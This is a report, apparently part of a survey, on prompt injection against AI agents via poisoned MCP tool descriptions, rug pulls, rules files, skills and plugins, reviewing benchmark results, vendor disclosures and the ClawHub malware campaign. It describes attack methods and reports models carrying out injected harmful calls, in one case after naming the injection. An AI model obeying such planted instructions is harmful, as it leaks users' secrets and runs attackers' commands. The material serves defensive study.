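An attack counted as successful if the model asked to use a genuine tool to do what the attacker wanted. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-14b, with its reasoning mode turned off, had the lowest, at 5.1%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates don't describe the strongest models of late 2026.

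Wang, Gao and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their best evidence is that turning on Qwen3-8b's reasoning mode, in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers, raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. Comparisons between model families support the idea less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is more capable than Microsoft's Phi-4, but the attacks succeeded against it 34.3% of the time, compared with 70.2% for Phi-4.

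The most successful attacks altered one argument of a call that the user wanted, as the WhatsApp attack did. They worked 46.7% of the time on average. The model still calls the right tool, so there is less to suggest that anything is wrong. Models rarely refused outright, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually just carried on with the user's request, with no sign that it had recognised the threat.

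Wang, Gao and colleagues also tried the reverse of Beurer-Kellner and Fischer's change. They took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark for attacks through tool results, and put them into tool descriptions. The success rate on Qwen3-8b was 0.1% with reasoning and zero without it. They propose that a command in a tool's result works because it is the most recent text in the prompt, whereas a description is one of many and has no effect unless it indicates when to act. This contradicts Beurer-Kellner and Fischer's suggestion that results are less prominent than descriptions. Neither team tested its explanation, but both found that wording made for one position did poorly in the other. A model's score on a test of poisoned results is therefore a weak guide to how it handles poisoned descriptions.

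Li and colleagues, including two members of the MCPTox group, tested whether descriptions written and revised by software would succeed more often. They used the 548 MCPTox cases in which the poisoned description is meant to make the model respond to a request for one genuine tool by calling another, without calling the poisoned tool itself. They ran each of 12 model settings once. The table gives success rates for seven of them, and its first column of figures shows MCPTox's published results for the same type of attack.

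| Model | Original descriptions, Wang, Gao and colleagues | Original descriptions, rerun by Li and colleagues | Software-written descriptions, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.2% | 48.2% | 84.2% |
| o1-mini | 56.7% | 59.5% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.3% | 44.8% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.4% | 54.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 66.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.2% | 46.0% | 47.6% |
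| Qwen3-8b, reasoning off | 1.7% | 4.3% | 7.4% |

The software-written descriptions improved on the originals by more than ten percentage points in eight of the 12 settings, but made almost no difference for DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The highest figure, 84.2%, comes from GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. The two teams' results for the original descriptions on that model are 47 points apart. That gap is far too large to be chance over 548 cases, and probably reflects a difference in how the teams ran or scored the model. The result for o1-mini is nearly as high and easier to trust, because the two teams' results for the original descriptions almost agree on that model.

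Both studies measure whether the model complies, not whether harm results. They assume that the user has already installed the poisoned server, and they score the tool call that the model requests. In a real product, the user might reject that call or the assistant might lack permission to make it, so the share of attempts that end in theft could be much lower. MCPTox also counts an attack as failed if the model calls the poisoned tool itself, because the attack was supposed to avoid that call. This happened in about 19% of the failed attacks, and on a hostile server the call could do damage of its own.

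### What MCP asks of clients

The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, requires clients to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Annotations are an optional field, separate from the description, in which a server makes claims about a tool's behaviour, for instance that it only reads data. The rule doesn't mention the description field, where Invariant Labs put its instructions.

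The overview page published with the previous version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) has a broader principle that implementers should distrust "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations" unless they come from a trusted server. The principle was still in a July 2026 draft, two weeks before the current release. Read broadly, it covers poisoned descriptions, but it is a recommendation ("should"), while the rule on annotations is a requirement ("must").

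Calling a description untrusted also doesn't settle what the client should do with it. A client can easily ignore an untrusted annotation, for example by asking for confirmation even when a tool is marked as read-only. It can't ignore the description in the same way, because the model needs it to use the tool. According to a March post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use an annotation it couldn't trust. The maintainers decided to call annotations hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them. They also warn that a server can provide false annotations, and that anyone who needs a guarantee should rely on network controls or a sandbox.

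The exception for trusted servers is also a problem because, as the March post acknowledges, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user installs it. By that standard, the warning about untrusted descriptions would not have applied to the fact-of-the-day server.

MCP does little about rug pulls. It allows a server's tool list to change and recommends that the server notify any client that has subscribed to such notices. The notice goes to the client software, which need not tell the user, and a malicious server can choose not to send one. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists new rules on how long a client may treat a stored tool list as current, but no requirement to compare a new definition with the approved one or ask for approval again. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer had recommended such a comparison in April 2025, using a checksum, a short value computed from the text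 that changes if the text does. MCP's draft changes since the July release are minor and concern other matters.

In May 2026, the US National Security Agency judged in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that the version of the protocol then in force fell short on security. The July version recommends that clients validate a tool's results before passing them to the model. It also requires some clients to reject tool definitions with certain formatting errors, but it does not recommend that clients check the instructions in a tool's description.

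## How often poisoned tool descriptions succeed, and who should check them

MCPTox and the follow-up study by Li and colleagues scored only the tool call that a model requested. In a working agent, other software decides what happens to that request. Many developers build agents on a framework, a code library that fetches tool definitions from MCP servers, puts them in the prompt and carries out the calls the model requests. A framework could reject a poisoned description before the model reads it, or block the harmful call afterwards. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), a security workshop paper by two researchers at the software company Dynatrace, tested whether popular frameworks do either.

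### A planted secret and a listening server

The researchers chose eleven frameworks with more than 500,000 downloads a month each, and added a baseline that used OpenAI's programming interface with no framework, which the paper counts as a twelfth framework. They tested every combination of these twelve with 18 models from nine providers and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 runs.

In each run, the agent could use two MCP servers. The honest one offered five working tools, three for handling files and two for exchanging data over the web, and the malicious one offered tools with poisoned metadata. The agent's working folder held a file containing a unique secret. The researchers gave the agent a harmless request and recorded every tool call it made. A separate program, which they call a canary server, stood in for the attacker's machine and logged every request it received.

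They skipped 268 runs, mostly because a framework did not support GPT-5.5, and another 237 ended in errors. That leaves 9,215 scored runs. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of them, or 22.9%, but the evidence of success varies in strength:

| Evidence | Runs | Share of scored runs |
|---|---|---|
| The secret arrived at the canary server | 255 | 2.8% |
| A request arrived at the canary server without the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
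| The agent made a tool call that the attacker wanted, but nothing arrived | 1,371 | 14.9% |
| All successes | 2,113 | 22.9% |

The headline rate of 22.9% is therefore not a rate of theft. The researchers verified a theft in about one scored run in 36.

However, 2.8% probably underestimates what a real attacker would obtain, because most of the 1,371 runs in the weakest category could not have produced a receipt. Only the honest server's two web tools could contact the canary server. In 1,067 runs, the agent put the canary server's address in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools, which logged the call and returned a canned reply without sending anything on. A real attacker would receive whatever such a call contained, as Invariant Labs showed with its adding tool. But a run could count as a success even if the call contained only the address, which is not stolen data. If all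 1,067 calls had also contained the secret, the share of thefts would have been 14.3%.

Another 290 runs counted because the agent read the planted file, which involves no network traffic. In the remaining 14, the agent called a tool that the scenario did not allow.

Shaikh and Montaruli checked 1,259 transcripts by hand and found that the automatic verdicts held up. They also ran all 9,720 combinations twice. The overall success rate differed by 0.1 percentage points, and 93.5% of the combinations received the same verdict both times. The main uncertainty is therefore how to interpret the successes rather than how many there were.

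### From 0.4% to 49.7%

The choice of model made more difference than the choice of framework. The table gives results for nine of the 18 models.

| Model | Successful attacks | Scored runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
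| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted the attacks better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did much worse than Mistral Large 2, so a company can't assume that upgrading a model will make its agent safer. Claude Fable 5 has fewer scored runs partly because its provider's content filter stopped many of them before the model produced any output. The paper classes those runs as errors and leaves them out of the scores. The attack failed in those runs too, so excluding them doesn't make the model's results look better.

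DeepSeek-R1's low rate is harder to interpret. The model complied in 57 to 66% of the MCPTox cases that Li and colleagues reused. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model completed its task when nothing was poisoned, so a model that rarely used its tools would have looked resistant. That may explain part of the difference between the two results, though the tests also used different attacks and different criteria for success.

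Some models recognised the attack. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 complied in only ten runs, but in four of those it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. Four runs are too few to estimate how common this is. They show, however, that a warning in a model's reply is not a safeguard by itself, because a harness that runs calls automatically will run the harmful call despite the warning, and a user who reads it might learn of the theft as it happens.

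The 45 scenarios derive from published techniques, so a low rate may partly reflect training on similar attacks. Every model faced the same scenarios, and an attacker who revised the text against a particular model could do better. Each run consisted of a single user request, whereas a real session can last for hours and give a poisoned description many more chances to take effect. The rates describe the models as their providers served them on 22–24 July 2026, and later updates could raise or lower the rates.

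### Why most frameworks made little difference

Eight of the eleven frameworks had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the baseline with no framework had a rate of 25.3%. Shaikh and Montaruli also read the frameworks' code and found that all eleven pass descriptions from the server to the model without checking them. Similar rates would be expected from software that only relays the text.

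For a given model, the highest and lowest rates across those nine setups typically differed by about ten percentage points, and for Llama 4 Maverick by 36.5. The choice of framework can therefore change a particular model's rate considerably, even though the differences largely cancel out when averaged across all 18 models.

The way the test handled duplicate tool names may also have made the frameworks look more alike than they are. In 14 of the 45 scenarios, the malicious server gave its tool the same name as one of the honest server's tools. Some frameworks fail when this happens, or drop one of the two definitions. For five frameworks, the researchers therefore merged the tool lists themselves and kept the malicious definition. This allowed the tests to run, but it may have removed an accidental protection that users of those frameworks have.

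Pydantic AI kept its protection because it refuses to register two tools with the same name. This check stopped 250 runs before the model was called, and the attack succeeded in only 16.6% of all runs. Without those 250 runs, it succeeded in 123 of 492, or 25.0%, almost the same as the baseline, so the framework's advantage comes from the name check alone. An attacker could avoid the check by choosing an unused name, but the check takes little effort and blocks tools that impersonate trusted ones by reusing their names.

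AG2 had the lowest rate, at 4.6%, and no request from it reached the canary server. The models still generated the harmful calls, but AG2's executor, the part that carries out tool calls, rarely completed them. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as a hardened framework, because a developer who connected the tools differently could lose the protection. Since nobody measured ordinary task completion, the executor may have been just as unreliable with calls that a user wanted.

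The smolagents framework did worse than no framework, with a rate of 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as Python code and has the model write code to use them. The researchers suggest that safety training on conventional tool definitions carries over poorly to this format.

### What a simple scanner catches

Shaikh and Montaruli then built a scanner that performs the kind of check the frameworks lack. It examines each tool description when the agent first connects to a server, and it doesn't need a language model. It flags any description that contains a command followed by a tool name or web address, contains certain kinds of encoded text, or is longer than 500 characters.

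The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios. It also flagged 9 of 125 (7.2%) harmless descriptions taken from ten public servers. The check for commands accounted for all 20 rejections, and the other two checks added only false alarms. The 25 scenarios that passed either placed their instructions outside the description or worded them in ways the patterns did not cover.

Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions with instructions to use another tool from the same server, for example because the other tool handles text files better. Such instructions are useful, but they have the same form as an attack that directs the model to a trusted tool. Stricter patterns would catch more attacks but also flag more useful advice. At the measured rate, a user with 50 honest tools would see three or four warnings and might soon start dismissing them.

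Although the scanner rejected 20 scenarios, it might not have prevented 44% of the successful attacks, because some scenarios succeeded far more often than others. The researchers did not repeat the main test with the scanner switched on. The scanner could also do worse against real attackers, who could test their text against a public scanner before using it. The researchers call scanning a partial control and want developers to combine it with checks on tool results and on changes to descriptions.

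### What seven assistants show their users

The frameworks test ran without a person to approve each call. Finished assistants usually have a person do this, and their makers can add other protections. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, tested seven such products in November 2025. They connected each one to a malicious server on an isolated machine and tried four attacks: reading private files, secretly logging the user's tool calls, producing a deceptive link, and downloading and running a script.

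A result counted as safe if the product prevented the attack, partial if the attack ran with warnings or limits, and unsafe if the attack finished undetected. Of the 28 results, 16 were safe, seven partial and five unsafe. The paper also assesses how much of a tool call's content each product displays and whether it warns users about risky actions.

| Product | Safe | Partial | Unsafe | Display of the call's content | Risk warnings |
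|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 3 | 1 | 0 | Partial | Yes |
| Claude Code | 3 | 1 | 0 | Partial | Some |
| Continue | 3 | 1 | 0 | Partial | Some |
| Gemini CLI | 3 | 1 | 0 | Partial | Some |
| Cline | 3 | 0 | 1 | Full | Yes |
| Langflow | 1 | 3 | 0 | Poor | Some |
| Cursor | 0 | 0 | 4 | Poor | None |

Cursor failed all four tests. The file-reading attack closely followed Invariant Labs' adding-tool demonstration from seven months earlier, and it still worked. Cursor again asked the user to approve the call but did not warn them of the risk.

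Only Cline displayed all of a call's content clearly. In the other products, users had to scroll to find some values or could not see them in full. Five of the seven products accepted new tool descriptions without checking their content, and Huang and colleagues rated the checks in Cline and Gemini CLI as partial. They found complete records of tool calls only in Cline, so users of the other products might struggle to reconstruct an attack afterwards.

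These results are a much weaker basis for ranking products than the table suggests. The paper reports one rating per attack and no success rates over repeated attempts, although a model can resist an attack once and comply the next time. The products also ran different models. Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Cursor chose among several models, so Cursor's failures could come from the model, the product or both.

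Huang and colleagues say Cline detects injections by pattern, but their example is a sentence announcing "an important security concern", which the model could have written itself. Elsewhere they say the file-reading attack was blocked in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused. Claude Code ran the same model but only partly stopped that attack, so the product may also matter, or the difference may be chance. The script test is also ambiguous. Cursor and Cline ran the script "when explicitly instructed", so the poisoned description alone might not have been enough to make them run it.

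The findings about displays are more reliable because they describe fixed features of each version rather than a model's variable behaviour. But all seven products have probably changed since November 2025.

### Five rejected reports

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations before publishing their study. The organisations rejected all five, for different reasons.

When the maintainers of MCP's software development kits received a report about rug pulls (tool descriptions changed after approval), they replied that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls", not a notification that the attacker controls. They are right about the notification, because a hostile server can withhold it. But reviewers can only check what the host displays, and six of the seven products that Huang and colleagues examined did not clearly show everything a call contained.

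LangChain, the most downloaded framework in the study, rejected two reports. In response to one, it said that its library should pass on information exactly as the MCP server supplies it and was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". The other report concerned a function that skips checking a tool call's arguments against the tool's schema. LangChain said the function worked as intended. Shaikh and Montaruli take these replies to mean that model providers should deal with the problem, although the passages they quote do not mention model providers.

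The report to Microsoft was about AutoGen, a framework related to AG2 but separate from it. Microsoft answered that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and that AutoGen's documentation describes such servers as trusted. The German company deepset, which makes Haystack, similarly called the behaviour "trusted configuration" and said that users should vet an outside server as they would any other outside service. It agreed to make this clearer in its documentation.

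Shaikh and Montaruli reply that this trust does not match how people obtain servers. Developers distribute them as packages and through public registries, so an attacker only has to publish one that somebody installs. They describe an "accountability vacuum" in which each organisation holds another responsible. In practice, this leaves the model as the only defence, and they note that no model provider guarantees by contract that its model will resist injection.

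The rejections are weaker evidence of neglect than that phrase implies. Organisations judge a vulnerability report by whether the program departs from its intended design, and a library meant to relay text is working as designed even when the text is hostile. Each organisation could consistently reject the report and still think that somebody should check descriptions. But together, the replies leave most of the checking to the user or the company running the agent, who may not be able to see the descriptions.

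### The case for trusting an installed server

The best argument for the vendors' position concerns servers that run on the user's own machine. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that the client starts such a server as an ordinary program, often with the same privileges as the client. A malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". It can open the user's private files and send them away directly, so it gains little from persuading a model to do the same. On this view, the decision that matters is whether to install the program, because checking its descriptions afterwards would not remove the larger danger.

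This argument applies quite well to Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment, in which the malicious server ran as a local program on the same machine as the planted secret. They point out that the same poisoned text would travel over the internet unchanged, but they did not test remote servers.

The argument largely fails for a remote server, which runs on someone else's machine and receives only what the client sends it. It can't open the user's files, and a poisoned description may be its only means of reaching them. The argument also largely fails for a local server that the user has sandboxed, because its description can steer the assistant into using other tools that have no such limits. There are many remote servers, and one survey that Shaikh and Montaruli cite examined 7,973 of them.

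Even with an unrestricted local server, poisoned text has some advantages for an attacker. The server's code can be harmless, so a reviewer or a malware scanner that examines only what the code does will find nothing wrong. The assistant may also have access, through other servers, to online accounts that the malicious server has no credentials for.

The trust argument also depends on a server staying the same after the user approves it. Microsoft's incident response team disputed this assumption in June 2026, in advice to companies that run agents. In its example, a finance team connects an agent to an outside server for checking suppliers' bank details. The person responsible for the service approves the server without a separate security review. A developer later changes the tool's description but not its name or visible summary. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier,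 the agent gathers thirty unpaid invoices and sends a summary of them to the server, while the analyst sees a normal answer.

Microsoft reports that it observed such techniques in 2026 against a growing range of business agents, though it identifies no victims. Its post, which also promotes its own security products, advises companies to treat tool descriptions as system prompts and to review every change to them on important agents. This advice is for those who run agents, not those who write frameworks, so it does not strictly contradict the company's reply about AutoGen. But that reply relies on a documented assumption of trust, and the advice is for cases where that assumption has become false.

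The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires servers to sanitise what their tools return, even though the server's operator may be the attacker. Clients only "should" ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and log tool use. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the July 2026 revision as moving important security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators. Kale (2026), who spent two years building agents that use MCP, reads the revision the same way in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*.

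The host, or the framework inside it, is well placed to do at least part of the checking. In March, Model Context Protocol's maintainers observed that a tool's risk depends on which other tools are in the same session. A single server's author can't know what those other tools are, and a model provider doesn't know which publishers a company has decided to trust. The host has the full list of tools and can ask the user a question before any description reaches the model.

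Deciding whether a description is malicious would still be hard, as the scanner's false alarms show. It is much easier to detect that a description has changed, by comparing checksums as Beurer-Kellner and Fischer recommended. This would not catch a description poisoned from the start, but it would have exposed the changes in the WhatsApp and invoice examples. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined makes this comparison.

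## Rules files, skills and plugins that assistants load as instructions

Rules files, skills and plugins are harder to police than tool descriptions because developers use them to give an assistant instructions. A reviewer can object to a tool description that tells the assistant to read a private key, because a description is supposed to describe the tool. A rules file gives a coding assistant standing instructions for a project, such as how to name files or which tests to run. A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that lets an assistant do a new kind of task. A plugin is a larger package that can combine skills with settings for MCP servers and other components.

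### Text the assistant is meant to obey

The harness presents a rules file to the model as instructions, whereas text planted in a bug report works only if the model treats a stranger's words as instructions. Red Hat (2026), a software company, warns in its advice on Claude Code plugins that a skill's text also becomes part of the model's instructions and comes from a source the user already trusts. The attacker's main task is therefore to get the rules file or skill loaded.

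Training a model to respect role labels does little against this attack because the file is correctly labeled as instructions. The model can still refuse a plainly harmful action, such as sending access keys to an unknown server. But many harmful actions look like ordinary setup work when described in neutral language, and an assistant that questioned every setup step in a rules file would be of little use.

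Conventional security scanners also miss much of the danger. *SkillGate* (2026) points out that they examine source code, whereas a skill can do harm through plain prose. The paper proposes a filter that classifies each skill before the assistant receives it.

### How the files arrive and how long they stay

| | Rules file | Skill | Plugin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual way in | Inside a cloned project, or copied from an online collection | From a marketplace, inside a cloned project, or copied from a colleague | From a marketplace, then through updates |
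| Usual review | Whatever the project's maintainers do | Often none | Some marketplaces approve one specific version |
| How long it lasts | Until someone edits or deletes it | Until someone removes it | Until someone removes it, though an update can change its contents |

*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) describes how skills spread at Transurban, a toll-road company that took part in the research. Developers download them from public marketplaces, clone open-source projects that contain them, and copy them between the company's own repositories. They trust skills as they would a project's source code, but skills rarely go through code review or security scanning first.

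Marketplaces may not check skills. According to *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), anyone with a text file and a week-old GitHub account can publish one. Nobody reviews the skill's security, and no digital signature confirms who wrote it.

These files also last longer than most planted text. An instruction in a bug report affects only the sessions in which an assistant reads that report, while a poisoned rules file can affect every session of every developer who has a copy of the project. Deleting the original does not delete the copies. A plugin can also add instructions to a rules file. Firmis' *Codex Plugins*, a security vendor's guide, notes that Codex loads AGENTS.md into every session, so a plugin that writes to it once can affect later sessions. Uninstalling the plugin would not necessarily remove what it wrote.

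Skills and plugins are also becoming easier to move between products. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere (the maker of Cursor) published a shared plugin format, Agent Plugins 1.0, on 6 August 2026. Developers can use it to package a plugin once for several products, and attackers can probably do the same with a malicious plugin.

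### The AIShellJack experiment

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how well poisoned rules files work. They built a testing system called AIShellJack with 314 payloads, each a request for one harmful action, written in neutral language. The actions cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use. The actions include listing the files on a machine, creating user accounts and searching for stored passwords.

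The researchers took five rules files from an online collection that more than 33,000 GitHub users had starred, and paired each file with a real codebase. In each test, they added one payload to the rules file, asked the assistant to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does), and recorded the commands the assistant ran. They tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with all commands approved automatically, and ran each test once.

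Attack success rates ranged from 41% to 84%, depending on the editor, model and codebase. The researchers compared editors and models on a single TypeScript codebase:

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen automatically by the editor | 83.4% | Not available |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |

Across the five codebases, with Cursor choosing the model, the rate varied from 66.9% to 84.1%. It varied more by type of attack, from 55.6% for exfiltration to 93.3% for gaining initial access to a system. The exfiltration figure comes from only nine payloads and the initial access figure from only three, each tried on five codebases. The rate for discovery, which means exploring a machine to see what is on it, was 91.1% and is more reliable because it comes from 56 payloads.

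How easily a model could be steered also depended on the editor. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to steer than Claude 4 Sonnet in Cursor, but harder in Copilot. Most agent frameworks made little difference in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. The choice of editor had a larger effect, perhaps because a finished editor adds its own instructions and tools.

AIShellJack scored the commands an assistant ran, whereas MCPTox scored the calls a model requested. AIShellJack's software counted a partial match with the intended command as a success, which could have inflated the rates. However, two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand and agreed with its scoring 99.1% of the time. They also found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole action. The larger limitation is that the tests approved commands automatically. A developer who reviewed each command might have stopped some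 of the attacks, although Liu and colleagues note that developers often turn approvals off to work faster.

The wording of the poisoned rule affected the attack's success far more than the user's request did. In a smaller test with 20 payloads, the researchers tried five different requests, and the attack succeeded 15 to 19 times out of 20 with each, even though four of the requests did not mention the rules file. When they presented the same 20 actions in five different ways, the attack succeeded 0, 1, 15, 17 and 19 times. An attacker therefore has to word the rule effectively as well as get the file loaded, but can test wordings in advance on their own copy of the assistant.

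The payloads could leave the assistant to work out some of the commands. Following one payload's instruction to obtain cloud credentials, the assistant searched the whole disk, then narrowed its search to the users' home folders. A conventional malicious script might have failed on an unfamiliar machine.

Blocking terminal commands would not remove the risk, because an assistant that edits code can still leave harmful code in the project for someone to run later. When Liu and colleagues tested all 314 payloads on one codebase, the assistant wrote code containing potentially malicious patterns in 277 cases. Developers have to review the code an assistant writes as well as the commands it runs.

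### Tests on newer models

Yang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with skills instead of rules files. They took 471 attack commands from Atomic Red Team, the library of security tests that AIShellJack also draws on, and had six language models each describe every command as routine work, which produced 2,826 malicious skills. The researchers placed one skill at a time in a repository and asked an assistant to build a simple web app, again with every action approved automatically.

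Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, complied in 95.5% to 96.1% of completed runs, depending on the scoring method. Alibaba's Qwen Code, running Qwen3-Coder-Plus, complied in 71.6% to 74.0% of runs. The results were nearly the same whichever language model wrote the description, so an attacker would not need an expensive model to write a convincing skill.

Yang and colleagues regard these rates as a lower bound, because real attackers could use more elaborate methods. But parts of the experiment may have pushed the rates up. A run counted as a success even if the assistant only said it would execute the command, and the user's request told it to look for available skills and carry out the necessary steps. The Qwen Code figure is also less certain than its narrow range suggests. Three small language models judged each run, and on Qwen Code they agreed no more often than chance, although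 the final labels matched human judgements well.

The assistants explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 1.99% of runs. When an attack failed, the assistant had usually overlooked the planted step or mentioned it without acting on it, much as in MCPTox. Qwen Code sometimes declined because the step had nothing to do with building a web app. An assistant can check whether a command is relevant to the task without deciding whether it is malicious, though this check would miss a harmful step that resembled part of the task.

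Neither assistant ran a Claude or GPT model, and the models they ran are not among the strongest of late 2026. Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against the newest Claude models they tested. That result may not carry over to skills, because a model has more reason to ignore an order in a tool's description than one in a skill that the user installed. Gemini 3 Flash's results show that a newer model can still be very easy to steer.

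### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Criminals were publishing malicious skills by early 2026. Their main target was ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw, a self-hosted AI assistant (The Hacker News, 2026). The security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. Koi's researcher Oren Yomtov did the audit with help from an OpenClaw assistant and validated every finding.

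| How the skill caused harm | Skills |
|---|---|
| Documentation that required a fake "prerequisite", in a campaign Koi named ClawHavoc | 335 |
| Instructions to install a fake authentication tool | 3 |
| A backdoor hidden in otherwise working code | 2 |
| Code that sent the assistant's stored credentials to an outside address | 1 |

The ClawHavoc skills posed as useful products, including cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities and automatic updaters. Their documentation looked professional but required the user to install another program first. On a Mac, the program was Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals rent it out for $500 to $1,000 a month. On Windows, the program was a trojan that could record keystrokes.

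Most of these attacks were ordinary malware distributed through skills. In 338 of the 341 cases, the harmful program was a separate download, and in the other three the harmful code was in the skill itself. By Koi's account, none relied mainly on getting the model to misuse its tools. A user who followed the instructions by hand would have infected the machine without the assistant's involvement.

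Malware and poisoned instructions are not always clearly distinct, because the assistant reads the documentation too. If it has terminal access and installs the false prerequisite itself, the same sentence that would have deceived a person has worked as a prompt injection. This may help explain a different result from the security company Snyk, in a study by Beurer-Kellner, Milanta and others. According to Liu and colleagues, the study found that 91% of confirmed malicious skills combined prompt injection with conventional malware.

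Antivirus software can recognise the Atomic Stealer malware when it reaches the disk, whoever installed it. It has little to detect if a skill directs the assistant to collect private files with the tools it already has. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that a malicious skill can use the assistant's access to files, the command line and logged-in accounts without exploiting any software flaw.

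By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had meanwhile grown to more than 10,700. The malicious share had thus fallen from about 12% to under 8%. Other counts vary widely:

- Bitdefender reported malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks, according to Unit 42.
- Snyk found critical security issues in 13.4% of 3,984 skills, according to Liu and colleagues. A skill can have a critical issue without being malicious.
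- A survey of 98,380 skills from community registries, which Yang and colleagues cite, confirmed only 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%.

These studies covered different collections and used different standards of proof, so combining their results would not give a valid rate for all skills. They also count published skills, whether a skill had thousands of users or none. Koi's audit shows that criminals made a serious attempt to reach OpenClaw users, but not how many people they robbed.

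### Plugin4Shell and the unverified version

An attacker can also take over a skill or plugin that people already use. Such a takeover resembles a rug pull, in which a tool's definition changes after it has been approved. *Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, cites the company's earlier work on 925 skills in use that were open to takeover through their repositories, and gives the number of affected agents as 134,000.

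Some marketplaces guard against such changes by pinning plugins. A reviewer examines one version, and the marketplace lists it by its commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies an exact snapshot of the code. Anyone who installs the plugin should then receive that snapshot, even if the plugin's owner has since changed the repository. GitHub promised this for Copilot's plugins in its documentation, according to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026).

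AIR's researchers Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman found that four coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not check that they received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would install it while still recording the approved version. This could happen even if the marketplace and its reviewers had done nothing wrong. The attacker could be a dishonest author, someone who had stolen a maintainer's password, or a new owner of the repository.

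The agents treated the hash, which was metadata about the plugin, as proof of what they had installed. The attack did not involve persuading a model, but a substituted plugin can contain new instructions as well as new code, so the flaw also lets an attacker place text that the assistant will obey. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim only needs to have a plugin installed.

The fix is short. After fetching the plugin, the agent works out which version it actually has and stops unless this matches the pin. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes this as a one-line change. The agents' developers have to make it, because the agent resolves the pin on the user's machine, where the marketplace cannot check the result. AIR disclosed the flaw to the four vendors in June, and their responses differed:

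| Agent | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No reported fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google does not plan a fix because it is retiring the product for most users |

Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September. OpenAI's list of changes mentioned the new check, but the release notes for Claude Code did not, so users who rely on those notes to decide when to update could have missed it. Digital Matters found no sign of a fix for Copilot, no security advisory from any of the four vendors and no entry for the flaw in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Google moved Gemini CLI's consumer users to another product in June, but any company that still runs Gemini CLI remains exposed.

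AIR sells a marketplace and a filter that it says protected its customers, so it has an interest in presenting the flaw as serious. The millions of affected agents in its headline are agents that had the flaw, not machines that someone attacked. Two of the vendors changed their software in response to the technical finding, which does not depend on that number.

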